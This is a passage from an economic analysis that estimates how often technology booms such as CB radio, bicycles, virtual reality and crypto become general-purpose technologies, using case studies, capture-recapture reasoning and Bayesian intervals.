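Steam railways also reached their greatest length in 1916, at 254,037 miles, and shrank afterwards. They are not considered a failure, because most of the economy had already used them for decades. The interurbans never became that widely used, so they belong on the first rung.

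### CB radio in the 1970s

Citizens band (CB) radio lets ordinary people talk over short distances on channels set aside for them. For years, its main users were farmers, hobbyists and truck drivers. During the oil embargo of 1973, truckers used their sets to find fuel and to coordinate blockades of major roads. Television news covered the blockades for days, and a country song about truckers and their radios later became a hit.

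The sales figures come from *Citizens Band (CB) Radio Transceivers* (1978), a report by the US International Trade Commission (USITC), which investigated the industry just after the peak. Sales are the value of American makers' shipments plus imports, minus exports. The second column counts applications for the licence that every owner was supposed to get from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

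| Year | Sales | Licence applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | $47 million | not given |
| 1973 | $62 million | 282,846 |
| 1974 | $120 million | 527,086 |
| 1975 | $325 million | 2,587,799 |
| 1976 | $940 million | 5,424,192 |

CB radio sales grew twentyfold in four years, and their size relative to GDP rose from about 0.004% to almost exactly 0.05%. CB radio therefore only just counts as a revenue boom under the earlier rule, although it would pass more easily if sales were measured at shop prices.

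In the first half of 1977, CB radio sales were 31% lower than a year earlier. The Christian Science Monitor's *CB sales regain a steady footing* reports that they kept falling until 1979 and were rising moderately by 1980. One distributor then described the business as "steady and growing", so someone coding the case that year might have put it on the second rung. It belongs on the first rung because CB later shrank to a niche.

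Few people saw the fall coming. Bradley (1976), in *Citizens Band Radio Digest*, suggested that the number of licence holders could double within a year. This was nearly right, as there were over five million in July 1976 and the FCC had issued 9.8 million licences by the following May. But sales were already falling by then. AP's *CB Radio Guide* (1977) said that the number of sets in use "grows with every month of every year". That number can keep growing while sales collapse, as long as people keep the sets they have.

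Many in the trade blamed the FCC. In July 1976, it increased the number of channels from 23 to 40 and ruled that shops could not sell the old type of set after 1977. Customers waited for the new sets while shops sold off the old ones cheaply. Buyers cancelled about 58% of the 8.6 million radios they had ordered from Japanese manufacturers. The president of Hy-Gain, one of the largest American makers, told the USITC that anyone caught by surprise "could not have been in the CB business". Hy-Gain had to buy back at least $12 million of old sets from dealers. According to Time's *Hy-Gain Loses*, the company's sales fell from $96.8 million to $50.4 million and it filed for bankruptcy.

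American makers put more of the blame on cheap imports, while importers blamed weaker demand. In the USITC's survey, unsold stock began building up in May 1976, two months before the ruling. The FCC probably turned a slowdown into a crash, but it doesn't seem to have started the slowdown.

CB also shows how much a boom's appearance depends on which record a researcher finds. The United States took manufacturing censuses in 1972 and 1977, on either side of the peak. They covered American factories, but imports made up 89% of the market in 1976. Licence applications have other faults:

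- They jumped in March 1975, to nearly three times the February figure, because the FCC had cut the fee. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, expected the cut to encourage unlicensed operators to apply, so part of the apparent growth was probably existing users becoming legal.
- They rose by about 6% in the first half of 1977 while the value of sales fell by 31%, probably because sets had become much cheaper.
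- One licence could cover several radios. An importer estimated 2.2 sales per application, but estimates of unsold stock in the same investigation ranged from 3.5 million to 11.5 million sets.

The USITC still relied on the applications as the only available indicator of demand. The original forms may no longer exist, since the FCC (1977) asked for permission to dispose of them. In that request, the FCC said it was receiving a million new applications a month, although its own count for June was about 355,000. Later accounts may be no better. The Christian Science Monitor's *Breaker, Breaker* dates the peak to 1977, with over 11 million sets sold, a figure close to the importer's estimate for 1976.

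The USITC collected these figures only because the largest American maker had asked for protection from imports. Trade investigations and bankruptcy files are useful because they document industries in trouble. But a product that faded without a lawsuit or a petition would leave no such file.

It is hard to name an industry that CB changed, though some people found lasting uses for it. One man in California saved $50 to $100 a month in phone bills by driving up a mountain to talk over CB with relatives near the Mexican border.

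### When a failure feeds a success

The American bicycle industry collapsed, but cars owed a lot to bicycles. John Dunlop developed his pneumatic tyre for bicycles in 1888, and Clemson University's *The Automobile* argues that cars could not have competed with trains without such tyres and hard roads. It also credits two bicycle mechanics, Charles and Frank Duryea, with the first American car, in 1893. According to *The Bicycle Revolution*, cyclists campaigned for better roads before farmers did and helped persuade Congress to fund a federal road office in 1893. The car maker Hiram Percy Maxim thought the bicycle had created the demand for the car by showing people the advantage of fast personal transport without providing enough of it.

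This is a good case for the importance of the bicycle, but a weaker one for the boom. The tyre, the Duryea car and the road office all came before the American craze, which started in 1895. The craze probably trained mechanics and paid for factories that car makers later used. It also gave far more people the experience that Maxim described. But the Duryeas had worked from a published description of a German car, so American cars would presumably have arrived without the craze.

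The American bicycle boom should count as a failure in the base rate. Cars are counted separately, so calling bicycles a success because they contributed to cars would count one success twice. Crediting booms for their contributions to later technologies would also be hard to limit, since almost any industry that employs engineers for ten years contributes something to the next one. By that standard, even the interurban railways would get some credit for highways, because they carried gravel for building roads.

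Judging whether the money spent on a boom was wasted would require a different standard, and the bicycle boom did quite well by that standard. The separate column that links the light bulb to electric power can also show what a boom contributed to, so readers who want to credit those contributions can redo the count.

### Three shorter cases

American sales of home video games fell from about $3 billion a year in the early 1980s to roughly $100 million in 1985. Nintendo revived the market within a few years of the 1983 crash, and games have been a large industry ever since, so they belong on the second rung. A researcher who used a five-year window would have put them on the first, because the crash looked like the end of a fad.

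Personal digital assistants were pocket computers for calendars, contacts and notes. Palm, the leading maker, had sales of about $1.6 billion in its 2001 financial year, equal to 0.015% of American GDP. Smartphones soon did the same jobs, and the separate product disappeared. This report places personal digital assistants on the first rung and lists smartphones in the column for later technologies they contributed to.

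Enthusiasts in the early 2010s expected a 3D printer in every home, but MakerBot, the best-known maker of desktop machines, had sold only about 100,000 by 2016. The early boom was mostly in attention and share prices. Hobbyists and small workshops have since become a steady market for cheaper and better printers, which is enough for the second rung.

### An illustrative table

The table codes 22 booms, mostly in the United States, to demonstrate the method. It is not a complete census. The cases are well-known or convenient examples, and nobody has checked them all against the sales rule. Generative AI is excluded because the base rate is meant to help estimate its chances of becoming a general-purpose technology.

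| Boom | Rung | Reason | Fed or became part of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, from the 1830s | 3 | Most industries came to depend on them | |
| Electric power, from the 1880s | 3 | Factories reorganised around electric motors | |
| Bicycles, 1890s | 1 | Output fell by about 80% in five years | Motor cars |
| Interurban railways, 1900s | 1 | Nearly all closed by 1941 | |
| Motor cars, 1900s to 1920s | 3 | Changed freight, retail, farming and housing | |
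| Broadcast radio, 1920s | 2 | A lasting industry with few uses in others | |
| Television, 1950s | 2 | As for radio | Computer displays |
| Computers, from the 1950s | 3 | Most industries use them and invent with them | |
| Nuclear power, 1960s and 1970s | 2 | Orders dried up, but plants still supply about a fifth of American electricity | Electric power |
| Ten-speed bicycles, 1972 to 1974 | 2 | Sales doubled, then returned to their old level | |
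| CB radio, 1970s | 1 | Shrank to a niche | |
| Home video games, early 1980s | 2 | Crashed, then recovered | |
| Expert systems, 1980s | 1 | Shrank to niche uses | |
| Internet, 1990s | 3 | Most industries use it and invent with it | |
| Personal digital assistants, 1990s | 1 | The separate product disappeared | Smartphones |
| Smartphones, from 2007 | 3 (disputed) | Banks, shops and taxi firms built services on them | Internet |
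| Netbooks (small, cheap laptops), from 2008 | 1 | Tablets and better laptops replaced them | |
| 3D television, 2010s | 1 | Major makers had dropped it by 2017 | |
| Hadoop (software for spreading large data jobs over many computers), 2010s | 1 | Cloud services and newer software replaced most of it | Cloud computing |
| Consumer 3D printers, 2010s | 2 | Survived as a hobby and workshop tool | |
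| Virtual reality | Undecided | | |
| Crypto | Undecided | | |

Of the 20 decided cases, eight are on the first rung, six on the second, six on the third and none on the fourth. Thirty percent became general-purpose technologies, or 25% if smartphones count as part of the internet.

Neither figure is a usable base rate. Anyone would list railways, electric power and computers, but the eight collapsed industries are only the ones that came to mind. Adding 20 more failures like CB radio would cut the 30% figure to 15%.

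Applying the sales rule would raise the share instead. Palm's sales were less than a third of the required 0.05% of GDP. Cloudera, the largest specialist seller of Hadoop software, had annual revenue of under $1 billion, or less than 0.005% of GDP. Without those two cases, the share rises to six out of 18, or 33%, and expert systems and netbooks might also have to be excluded. Many of the recent failures that people remember were small industries that got a lot of press coverage. The most important missing cases are products that sold on the scale of CB radio but that few people now write about.

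### Estimating how many are missing

Biologists face a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If 40% of a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40% of all the fish.

Two lists of booms can take the place of the two catches. One researcher might search manufacturing censuses for products whose sales jumped, while another searches trade magazines without seeing the first list. Suppose that the first list has 20 booms, the second has 15, and six booms are on both. The first list then contains six of the second list's 15, or 40%. If it contains 40% of all booms, the total is

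20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

The researchers have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different booms, so about 21 are still missing.

The estimate is rough because the lists share only six cases. Four shared cases would have given an estimated total of 75, and eight would have given about 38. A standard correction for small samples adds one to the size of each list and to the number of shared cases, then subtracts one from the result, which gives 47. The 95% range runs from the 29 already found to about 67.

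These figures also assume that every boom is equally likely to be on a given list and that being on one list doesn't make a boom more likely to be on the other. For technology booms this is almost certainly false. Famous booms tend to be on both lists, which inflates the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are.

Suppose there are really 110 booms, 10 famous and 100 obscure. The first list includes all 10 famous booms and the second includes five of them. Each list also includes 10 obscure booms, and by chance one of those is on both lists.

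| | First list | Second list | On both | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Obscure | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Together | 20 | 15 | 6 | 50 | 110 |

The lists have the same lengths and the same overlap as before, but the estimate of 50 is less than half the true number. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer here, although a figure that depends on a single shared case would be very unreliable in practice. The method cannot account for products that left no trace in either kind of record.

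Some errors instead make the estimated total too high. A list built from factory censuses and one built from radio licences would share few cases because they cover different products. Lists also seem to share fewer cases than they do if a researcher fails to recognise that two names, such as the "Information Superhighway" and the internet, refer to the same boom.

Researchers could also split the lists by outcome to estimate the share of failures that the record contains, which is the main unknown in the survivorship correction. Suppose that there are four successes and both lists include all of them. The first list also has 16 failures and the second has 11, with two on both. The estimated number of failures is 16 × 11 ÷ 2 = 88, of which the researchers have found 25, or 28%. The success rate among the booms they have found is four in 29, about 14%, but the corrected rate is four in 92,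 just over 4%. If three failures had been on both lists instead of two, the estimate would drop to about 59 failures and the corrected rate would rise to just over 6%.

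## Undecided cases and the time window: virtual reality and crypto

Virtual reality and crypto have both been on sale for at least ten years, and neither has become a general-purpose technology. Whether they can fairly be called failures yet depends on the time window. A long window keeps slow successes from being counted as failures, but it leaves most recent booms undecided.

### How long electric power took

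Thomas Edison's company began selling electric power in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and that electricity lit only about 3% of homes. According to *the dynamo the computer and chatgpt*, an article on David's work, electric motors and lighting did not reach 50% until the 1920s.

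The gains in productivity came at about the same time. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* describes a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War and attributes it to factories organised around electric power, which needed less capital and produced more per worker. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries.

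David's main explanation for the delay is that factory owners already had working water or steam plants and would have lost money by replacing them early. Many kept the old shafts and turned them with an electric motor.

| Window, counted from 1882 | Electric power at the end of it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Mostly used for lighting and streetcars | Failure |
| 20 years | Motors supplied a small share of factory power | Failure |
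| 40 years | Motors supplied about half, and productivity was rising quickly | Success |

Under the sales rule, the window would open when yearly sales reached 0.05% of GDP, probably in the late 1880s. A forty-year window starting then would include most of the 1920s, so the result is the same.

The computer suggests a similar window. Bekar and colleagues write that it was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no definite point of change. Two cases are thin evidence, and newer technologies may spread faster because they can use existing networks and machines. But a window much shorter than 40 years would misclassify the standard example of a general-purpose technology.

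The drawback is that only booms from 1986 or earlier have had their full 40 years. Nine of the 22 booms in the illustrative table are younger, including the internet, whose outcome is already clear. It therefore makes sense to close some cases early. A technology can count as a success as soon as it meets the definition, but closing failures early is riskier. A rule that counted every technology with little use after 20 years as a failure would have rejected electric power in 1902. If the rule also required that use had stopped growing, electric power would have stayed undecided, because factories were installing more motors every year.

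### Virtual reality

Virtual reality headsets replace the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene that responds to head movements. Shipments peaked in 2021, during the pandemic. The research firm Omdia counts headsets together with display glasses, which people mostly use to watch videos and play games. Companies shipped 1.9 million of these devices in the first half of 2026, 38.7% fewer than a year earlier (Sellers, 2026, *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in the first half of 2026*). The glasses' share rose from 10.2% to 25.8%, so shipments of headsets alone fell from about 2.8 million to 1.4 million.

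Other research firms give different figures. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) puts the fall in virtual reality headsets at 18% for the second quarter. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) shows the whole market growing by 5.1% in that quarter, because sales of display glasses rose quickly.

| IDC category, second quarter of 2026 | Share of shipments | Change in a year |
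|---|---|---|
| Mixed-reality headsets, which can also show the room | 49.3% | −22.3% |
| Extended-reality (display) glasses | 46.0% | +79.8% |
| Virtual-reality headsets | 2.8% | −37.6% |
| Augmented-reality devices | 1.9% | +14.1% |

The category named "virtual reality" excludes Meta's Quest 3, the kind of headset most people mean by the term. The two headset categories together fell by about 23%.

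Meta, the largest headset maker, reports its headset sales as part of a division called Reality Labs. According to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026), the division's revenue fell 6% from a year earlier to $443 million in the third quarter of 2026, and it lost $4.13 billion. Headset revenue must have fallen by more than 6%, since Reality Labs also sells smart glasses and their sales grew. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) puts the division's losses since late 2020 at about $88 billion by mid-2026, and the third-quarter loss brings the total to about $92 billion.

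Attention to virtual reality and investment in it boomed, but its revenue almost certainly never did. In 2021, Meta's Reality Labs division had worldwide revenue of about $2.3 billion, equal to 0.01% of American GDP. The sales rule requires five times that share from American sales alone, and Meta had most of the market. Virtual reality therefore doesn't count as a revenue boom, but it belongs in broader samples, such as one built from Gartner's charts.

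The best evidence for eventual success comes from outside games. Counterpoint Research reports that demand has held up better among companies and governments, which use headsets to work with digital copies of real equipment and sites, than among consumers. It also expects demand to grow in robotics, particularly in China, where people wear headsets to control robots remotely and collect data. This kind of use matters most for the definition because another industry is developing new things with the technology.

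Headsets are also still improving. In spring 2027, Meta plans to sell virtual reality glasses that weigh about 100 grams, roughly a fifth as much as the Quest 3, although they need a separate computing unit on a cable and cost $1,299.99. Part of the 2026 slump has a temporary cause, because memory chips became more expensive and Meta passed the cost on to customers in April.

But the decline began long before the price rise, and by 2025 the market had shrunk for four years in a row. Lack of money can't explain this, given what Meta has spent. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, now says the company will release new virtual reality devices only when it has "major breakthroughs". Advanced Television's *VR market under pressure as AI smart glasses take-off* (2026) quotes an Omdia analyst who says Apple, Samsung and Huawei have also delayed or scaled back headsets in favour of lighter glasses.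 Meta has put Horizon Worlds, its main virtual world, into maintenance mode.

The history of electric power gives little reason to expect virtual reality to become a general-purpose technology. Electric power was slow to raise productivity, but its use kept growing, and factory owners had to replace expensive plants to benefit fully. A company can try a headset for a few hundred dollars. Virtual reality seems most likely to become a lasting but bounded industry, the second rung of the ladder of outcomes. Meta once hoped for far more, and a 2023 report it had commissioned estimated that virtual reality could contribute $760 billion to American GDP by 2035.

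### One case or two

The current wave of virtual reality follows an earlier one in the 1990s. Arcades installed virtual reality machines early in the decade, and in 1995 Nintendo released the Virtual Boy, a game console with a stereoscopic display. It sold fewer than a million units, and Nintendo dropped it within a year. Few consumer products followed until the start-up Oculus raised money for a new headset in 2012. Facebook, now Meta, bought Oculus in 2014, and several large companies were selling headsets by 2016.

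The two waves of virtual reality should be separate cases, because anyone using a base rate in 1995 would have been asking about the first wave, which came to nothing. One could also call them a single technology that has taken more than 30 years to mature, since the idea was the same and later engineers built on earlier research.

The distinction matters more when the time window is long. A forty-year window that starts with the first arcade machines ends in about 2031. If headsets became essential to most industries by then, a researcher who applied the window mechanically would count the 1990s wave as a success too. The same researcher would count the expert systems of the 1980s as a success if AI became a general-purpose technology in the 2020s.

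A case closes as a collapse once yearly sales have stayed below a fifth of their peak for five years in a row, and any later revival counts as a new case. Home video game sales recovered soon enough after 1983 to remain one case. American bicycle sales took decades to recover, so the 1970s boom is a separate case. Virtual reality's first wave closes as a failure around 2001, and its second wave remains open.

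Smart glasses raise the opposite problem, because if they became universal, enthusiasts could say that virtual reality had succeeded in another form. TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026) reports shipments of 3.5 million in one quarter, well over twice the number of headsets that Omdia counted in half a year. Many of these glasses have a camera and an AI assistant but cannot show a virtual scene, so they are a different product from the one people bought during the boom. They should be a separate case, with a note in the column for later technologies if headset research contributed to them.

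### Crypto

Crypto consists of digital tokens such as bitcoin and the services built around them. A blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, records who owns each token. Crypto's revenue is the fees customers pay, not the value of the tokens they trade, because someone who buys $1,000 of bitcoin has exchanged one asset for another.

Coinbase, the largest American exchange, shows how sharply these fees rise and fall.

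| Period | Coinbase's revenue, per year | Compared with American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.3 billion | 0.006% |
| 2021 | $7.8 billion | 0.033% |
| 2022 | $3.2 billion | 0.012% |
| 2024 | $6.6 billion | 0.022% |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | $4.9 billion | 0.015% |

Coinbase took in about $2.5 billion in its best quarter, at the end of 2021, twice as much as in the third quarter of 2026. *Coinbase Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that revenue fell by roughly 35% in a year because crypto prices were less volatile than they had been for several years, which discouraged trading.

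In 2021, Coinbase's revenue alone reached two-thirds of the 0.05% of GDP needed for a revenue boom. Other American exchanges, brokers and miners (companies that earn tokens by running the bitcoin network) might bring the total above the threshold, so crypto is a borderline case. The peaks of 2021 and 2024 belong to the same boom because, between them, Coinbase's revenue never fell below a fifth of its peak or below 0.01% of GDP.

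Most of crypto's revenue still comes from trading. The Taiwanese article *Coinbase第三季財報淨利7.19億美元 交易收入年減44%股價重挫* (蕃新聞, 2026) reports that Coinbase's third-quarter transaction revenue fell 44% in a year to $590 million. *Coinbase Q3 revenue drops 35% as derivatives, prediction markets gain ground* (Srinivasan, 2026) attributes 25% of that revenue to derivatives and prediction markets, where customers bet on events, rather than to buying and selling tokens. This diversification may help Coinbase, but a bet on an election is weak evidence that other industries need crypto.

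The most promising use outside trading is stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Coinbase earned $307 million from them in the third quarter, 5% more than in the previous quarter. Its customers held a record average of $22 billion in the stablecoin USDC, 49% more than a year earlier, while trading revenue was falling. This suggests demand for stablecoins no longer depends entirely on enthusiasm for crypto prices. However, Coinbase's stablecoin revenue is mainly a share of the interest on the reserves behind USDC, so it reflects interest rates and how much money people keep in stablecoins, not how many bills they pay with them.

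Transfer volumes are even easier to misread. Blockchains recorded roughly $27 trillion of stablecoin transfers in 2024. Visa's count, which filters out trading bots and other artificial activity, was under $6 trillion. Much of the activity Visa counted was probably still crypto trading. Neither total measures how many companies used stablecoins to pay suppliers or staff, which a researcher would need to know.

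The best case for crypto is that every industry makes payments, so a better way to make them could spread much further than headsets. PYMNTS's *This Week in Stablecoins* (2026) describes banks as adopting parts of blockchain inside regulated institutions while mostly avoiding the decentralised finance that enthusiasts had in mind. If companies built new products on programmable payments (ones that software releases when set conditions are met), crypto could meet the definition of a general-purpose technology.

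There are two main arguments against this. First, the cost advantage of stablecoins, often their main selling point, may not exist. PYMNTS's *Italy's Central Bank Finds Stablecoins Still Can't Beat Traditional Payments* (2026) covers separate studies by Italy's central bank and Project Agorá, an international project on cross-border payments. Neither found a systematic saving. Second, cheaper payments could, like the light bulb, bring a one-off benefit but lead to few further inventions. The job adverts described earlier give this second argument some support, because research jobs involving blockchain were few and highly concentrated in 2019.

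Trust and regulation could also limit its spread. Hackers stole $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, according to 蕃新聞. An American bill to regulate crypto markets stalled on September 15, as PYMNTS's *Stablecoin Weekly* (2026) reports, although Congress had passed a stablecoin law the year before.

Crypto as a whole looks more likely to end on the second rung than the third. Its chances of reaching the third are probably better than virtual reality's, because stablecoin balances are growing while headset sales are shrinking. If stablecoins become general-purpose, they should count as a separate technology that the crypto boom contributed to, because most customers in 2021 were buying a chance to trade tokens whose prices were rising.

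### Four ways to count undecided cases

Suppose a sample of 30 booms contains three successes, 22 failures and five undecided cases. The base rate depends on what happens to those five.

| Treatment of the five undecided booms | Calculation | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All count as failures | 3 ÷ 30 | 10% |
| Left out | 3 ÷ 25 | 12% |
| Each counts as 17% of a success | 3.85 ÷ 30 | 13% |
| All count as successes | 8 ÷ 30 | 27% |

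The true rate for these 30 booms must lie between 10% and 27%. Leaving out the undecided cases assumes that they will succeed as often as the decided ones. This is reasonable only if successes and failures take about equally long to become clear. If failures become clear sooner, successes will be overrepresented among the undecided cases.

The 17% comes from estimating that effect. It requires three numbers:

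- *p* is the chance that a boom succeeds, before anyone considers its age. Here it is 12%, the rate among decided cases.
- *u* is the share of eventual successes that are still undecided at a given age. If a quarter have settled by year ten, *u* is 75%.
- *v* is the share of eventual failures that are still undecided at that age. If half have settled by year ten, *v* is 50%.

Bayes' rule then gives

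P(success, given undecided) = *p* × *u* ÷ (*p* × *u* + (1 − *p*) × *v*)

Out of 100 booms, 12 would eventually succeed, and 9 of those would still be undecided at year ten. Of the 88 failures, 44 would also still be undecided. So 9 of the 53 undecided booms, or 17%, would eventually succeed. If all five undecided booms in the sample are ten years old, together they count as 0.85 of a success.

The calculation starts from 12%, which is slightly too low if failures settle sooner than successes. Putting the new rate back into the formula as *p* and repeating until the answer stops changing gives 13.1%, compared with 12.8% after one round.

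The settling times are the weak point because the sample has only three successes, and a quarter of them settling by year ten is less than one technology. The next table uses whole cases instead and still assumes that half of the failures have settled.

| Successes settled by year ten | Chance for a boom still undecided at ten | Base rate for the sample |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 21% | 13.6% |
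| One of three | 15% | 12.6% |
| Two of three | 8% | 11.4% |

Changing the history of one or two technologies moves an undecided boom's chance from 8% to 21%, but it hardly changes the base rate. Fractional counting is therefore much safer for estimating the rate in a large sample than for predicting what will happen to virtual reality.

The assumption about failures is also doubtful. CB radio and American bicycles collapsed within a few years, but a technology like television keeps selling and never becomes general-purpose. Such cases may take decades to settle. If only a quarter of failures had settled by year ten, the same share as for successes, an undecided boom would have a 12% chance of becoming general-purpose, and its age would not change that estimate.

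The fractions should depend only on age. Lowering virtual reality's fraction because of its poor sales, or raising another technology's because it seemed exciting, would mix the researcher's own forecasts into the historical record.

### When to close each case

As with the sales rule, researchers should fix the closing rules before they know the outcomes. The table lists proposed rules for both technologies. The window for virtual reality opens in 2016, when the main consumer headsets were on sale, and the window for crypto opens in 2021, when revenue surged.

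| Result | Virtual reality | Crypto |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Headset shipments stay below a fifth of their 2021 level for five years in a row. Earliest date: December 31, 2031 | Fee revenue stays below a fifth of its 2021 level for five years in a row. Earliest date: December 31, 2031 |
| Bounded industry, early decision | On December 31, 2036, fewer than 10% of firms use it, and the share is no higher than in 2031 | On December 31, 2041, fewer than 10% of firms use it, and the share is no higher than in 2036 |
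| General-purpose technology | It passes the test below at any time before the final date | The same |
| Final date, after which any surviving industry counts as bounded | December 31, 2056 | December 31, 2061 |

To count as general-purpose, a technology must be used by at least a quarter of firms in most broad industries in two consecutive yearly surveys. It must also support research across the economy. One possible standard is that research job adverts mentioning it are spread across industries at least as evenly as those mentioning machine learning were in 2019, when their Gini coefficient was 0.60. The technology must also still be improving, for example in price or performance.

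A device counts as virtual reality only if it shows a three-dimensional scene that responds to head movements. A firm counts as a crypto user only if it pays, receives payment or keeps records using a blockchain itself. If a bank uses a blockchain internally and its customers never notice, only the bank counts.

The thresholds are arbitrary, and anyone who sets them in 2026 already knows that headset sales fell. Applying them also requires a representative survey that asks firms about both technologies every year, as the Census Bureau's survey does about AI, and such a survey may not exist. Without one, the early decision would have to rely on job adverts, which can miss firms that use a technology without hiring anyone for it.

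## A worked estimate of the base rate

Six of the 20 decided booms in the illustrative table (30%) became general-purpose technologies. Turning that raw share into an estimate one decision at a time shows how much each decision changes the answer.

### The count

Of the 20, personal digital assistants and Hadoop were too small to pass the sales rule, and expert systems, netbooks and consumer 3D printers probably were too. Ten-speed bicycles fail because bicycle sales only doubled in the 1970s, and the rule requires at least a fivefold rise relative to GDP. That leaves 14 decided booms, of which two, the bicycles of the 1890s and 3D television, are doubtful.

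The sample still includes all six general-purpose technologies: railways, electric power, cars, computers, the internet and smartphones. The rate is therefore six in 14, or 43%. It would be ten in 14, or 71%, if it also counted radio, television, nuclear power and video games, which became lasting industries but not general-purpose technologies.

The strictest definition includes only steam, electrification and perhaps information technology. Under that definition, electric power and computers are the only successes. The internet and smartphones are later parts of information technology, and railways are one use of steam.

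The grid starts from this count and changes one choice at a time.

| Choice | Broad definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Main count | 6 of 14 (43%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| No minimum size | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Only booms at least 40 years old | 4 of 11 (36%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Success must come within 20 years | 4 of 14 (29%) | 0 of 14 (0%) |
| Crypto included as a failure | 6 of 15 (40%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
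| Crypto included as a success | 7 of 15 (47%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Table has half of all failures | 6 of 22 (27%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Table has a quarter of all failures | 6 of 38 (16%) | 2 of 38 (5%) |
| Table has a tenth of all failures | 6 of 86 (7%) | 2 of 86 (2%) |

Virtual reality is absent because its sales never came near the threshold. Crypto, the only undecided case left, has little effect on the estimate. The 20-year window has a larger effect because electric power and computers both took longer than that to spread.

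The number of missing failures affects the estimate most. If the table includes only a tenth of the failures, the broad rate is a sixth of what it would be if the table were complete. The definition of success has the next largest effect, since the strict rate is a third of the broad rate in most rows.

The last three rows assume that every missing boom failed. If three of the 72 missing booms in the bottom row had succeeded, the broad rate would be nine in 86, or 10%, instead of 7%.

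### How many failures are missing

A list compiled for another purpose gives a rough idea of the base rate. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, studied 30 products that went on sale in the United States between 1849 and 1984, from sewing machines to optical disc drives. Experts had judged each significant, and each had created a new industry. All 30 had a sales takeoff, a sudden steep rise after a slow start.

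Two of the 30 products, the car and the personal computer, correspond to entries on the list of 24 general-purpose technologies. The table of booms includes both, if personal computers count as computers. Of the other 28 products, it includes only radio, or radio and television if the cathode ray tube counts as television. Clothes washers, home freezers, microwave ovens and video recorders are among those missing. The table therefore includes both successes but only 4% to 7% of the rest.

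Some of the 28, such as electric blankets and ballpoint pens, probably sold too little to pass the sales rule. If only 10 to 20 of them passed, the table includes roughly a tenth of those. That makes the bottom row of the grid the best supported, although the evidence is only one or two matching products.

This comparison also covers only one kind of failure, the industry that lasted without becoming general-purpose. Bayus and colleagues left out unsuccessful products. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because their list includes products that looked like failures for a long time. Vacuum cleaners went on sale in 1911 and took off 23 years later, so a researcher in 1925 would have considered them a failure. The omission harms the base rate only when it excludes products like CB radio, which took off and then collapsed, because products that never took off had no boom to count.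 The table may have a larger share of booms that collapsed, because it deliberately includes forgotten ones, or a smaller share, because they are the easiest to forget.

### Sampling uncertainty

Even a complete and correctly coded list of booms would be a small sample. In the invented sample used earlier for undecided cases, three of the 25 decided booms succeeded, a rate of 12%. A true rate of 6% or 20% could easily have produced the same three successes.

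The textbook 95% interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, runs from −1% to 25% here. A success rate can't be negative, but the method has a worse flaw. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) show in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the interval often contains the true rate less than 95% of the time, even in large samples. With a true rate of 0.5% and 592 cases, it does so only 79% of the time. The Jeffreys interval is one of two alternatives they recommend for samples of 40 or fewer.

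It starts from a beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible rate between 0 and 1 is. The distribution has two parameters that work like counts of successes and failures. The Jeffreys prior sets both to one half, so before seeing any data the forecaster has in effect half a success and half a failure. After *x* successes in *n* cases, the distribution becomes

Beta(*x* + ½, *n* − *x* + ½)

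and its mean is (*x* + ½) ÷ (*n* + 1). For three successes in 25, that is 3.5 ÷ 26, or 13.5%. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a 95% interval from 3.5% to 28.7%.

Someone who started with the Jeffreys prior and then saw these 25 cases should be 95% sure that the underlying rate is between 3.5% and 28.7%. The choice of prior makes little difference here. A uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, gives a mean of 14.8%. The choice matters more when there are no successes. With none in 25 cases, the mean is 1.9% under the Jeffreys prior and 3.7% under the uniform prior.

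The 13.5% is also the probability that the next boom succeeds. For several future booms, the number of successes follows a beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for both chance and uncertainty about the rate. The chance that none of the next ten booms succeeds is 29%, compared with 24% if the rate were known to be 13.5%, because the true rate might be lower, which would make a long run of failures more likely.

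The 14 observed booms give an interval of 20% to 68%. Applying the same survivorship correction to the odds at each end gives the interval for the table. Calculating the interval from six successes out of 86 would make the estimate look too precise, because nobody has observed 72 of those cases.

| Share of failures in the table | Estimated base rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 16% | 6% to 35% |
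| A tenth | 7% | 2% to 18% |
| A twentieth | 4% | 1% to 10% |

The best single estimate is about 7%, on the broad definition. Each interval assumes a particular share of known failures. That share is a guess, so anything from 1% to 35% is possible. The intervals also treat the 14 cases as random draws from the booms on record, but they are the ones that came to mind.

### Booms that are not independent

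Electric light, electric power and the interurban railways all depended on cheap electricity from central stations. If generators had stayed expensive, all three would probably have failed, so counting them as three separate trials overstates the amount of independent evidence.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If the cases come in groups of equal size, it is roughly

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

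where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* is the correlation between outcomes within a group. For 25 booms in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the result is 25 ÷ 3, or about eight. One success in eight is close to the same observed rate as three in 25, but the Jeffreys interval now runs from 1.4% to 45%.

The 14 booms in the main count fall into about seven families:

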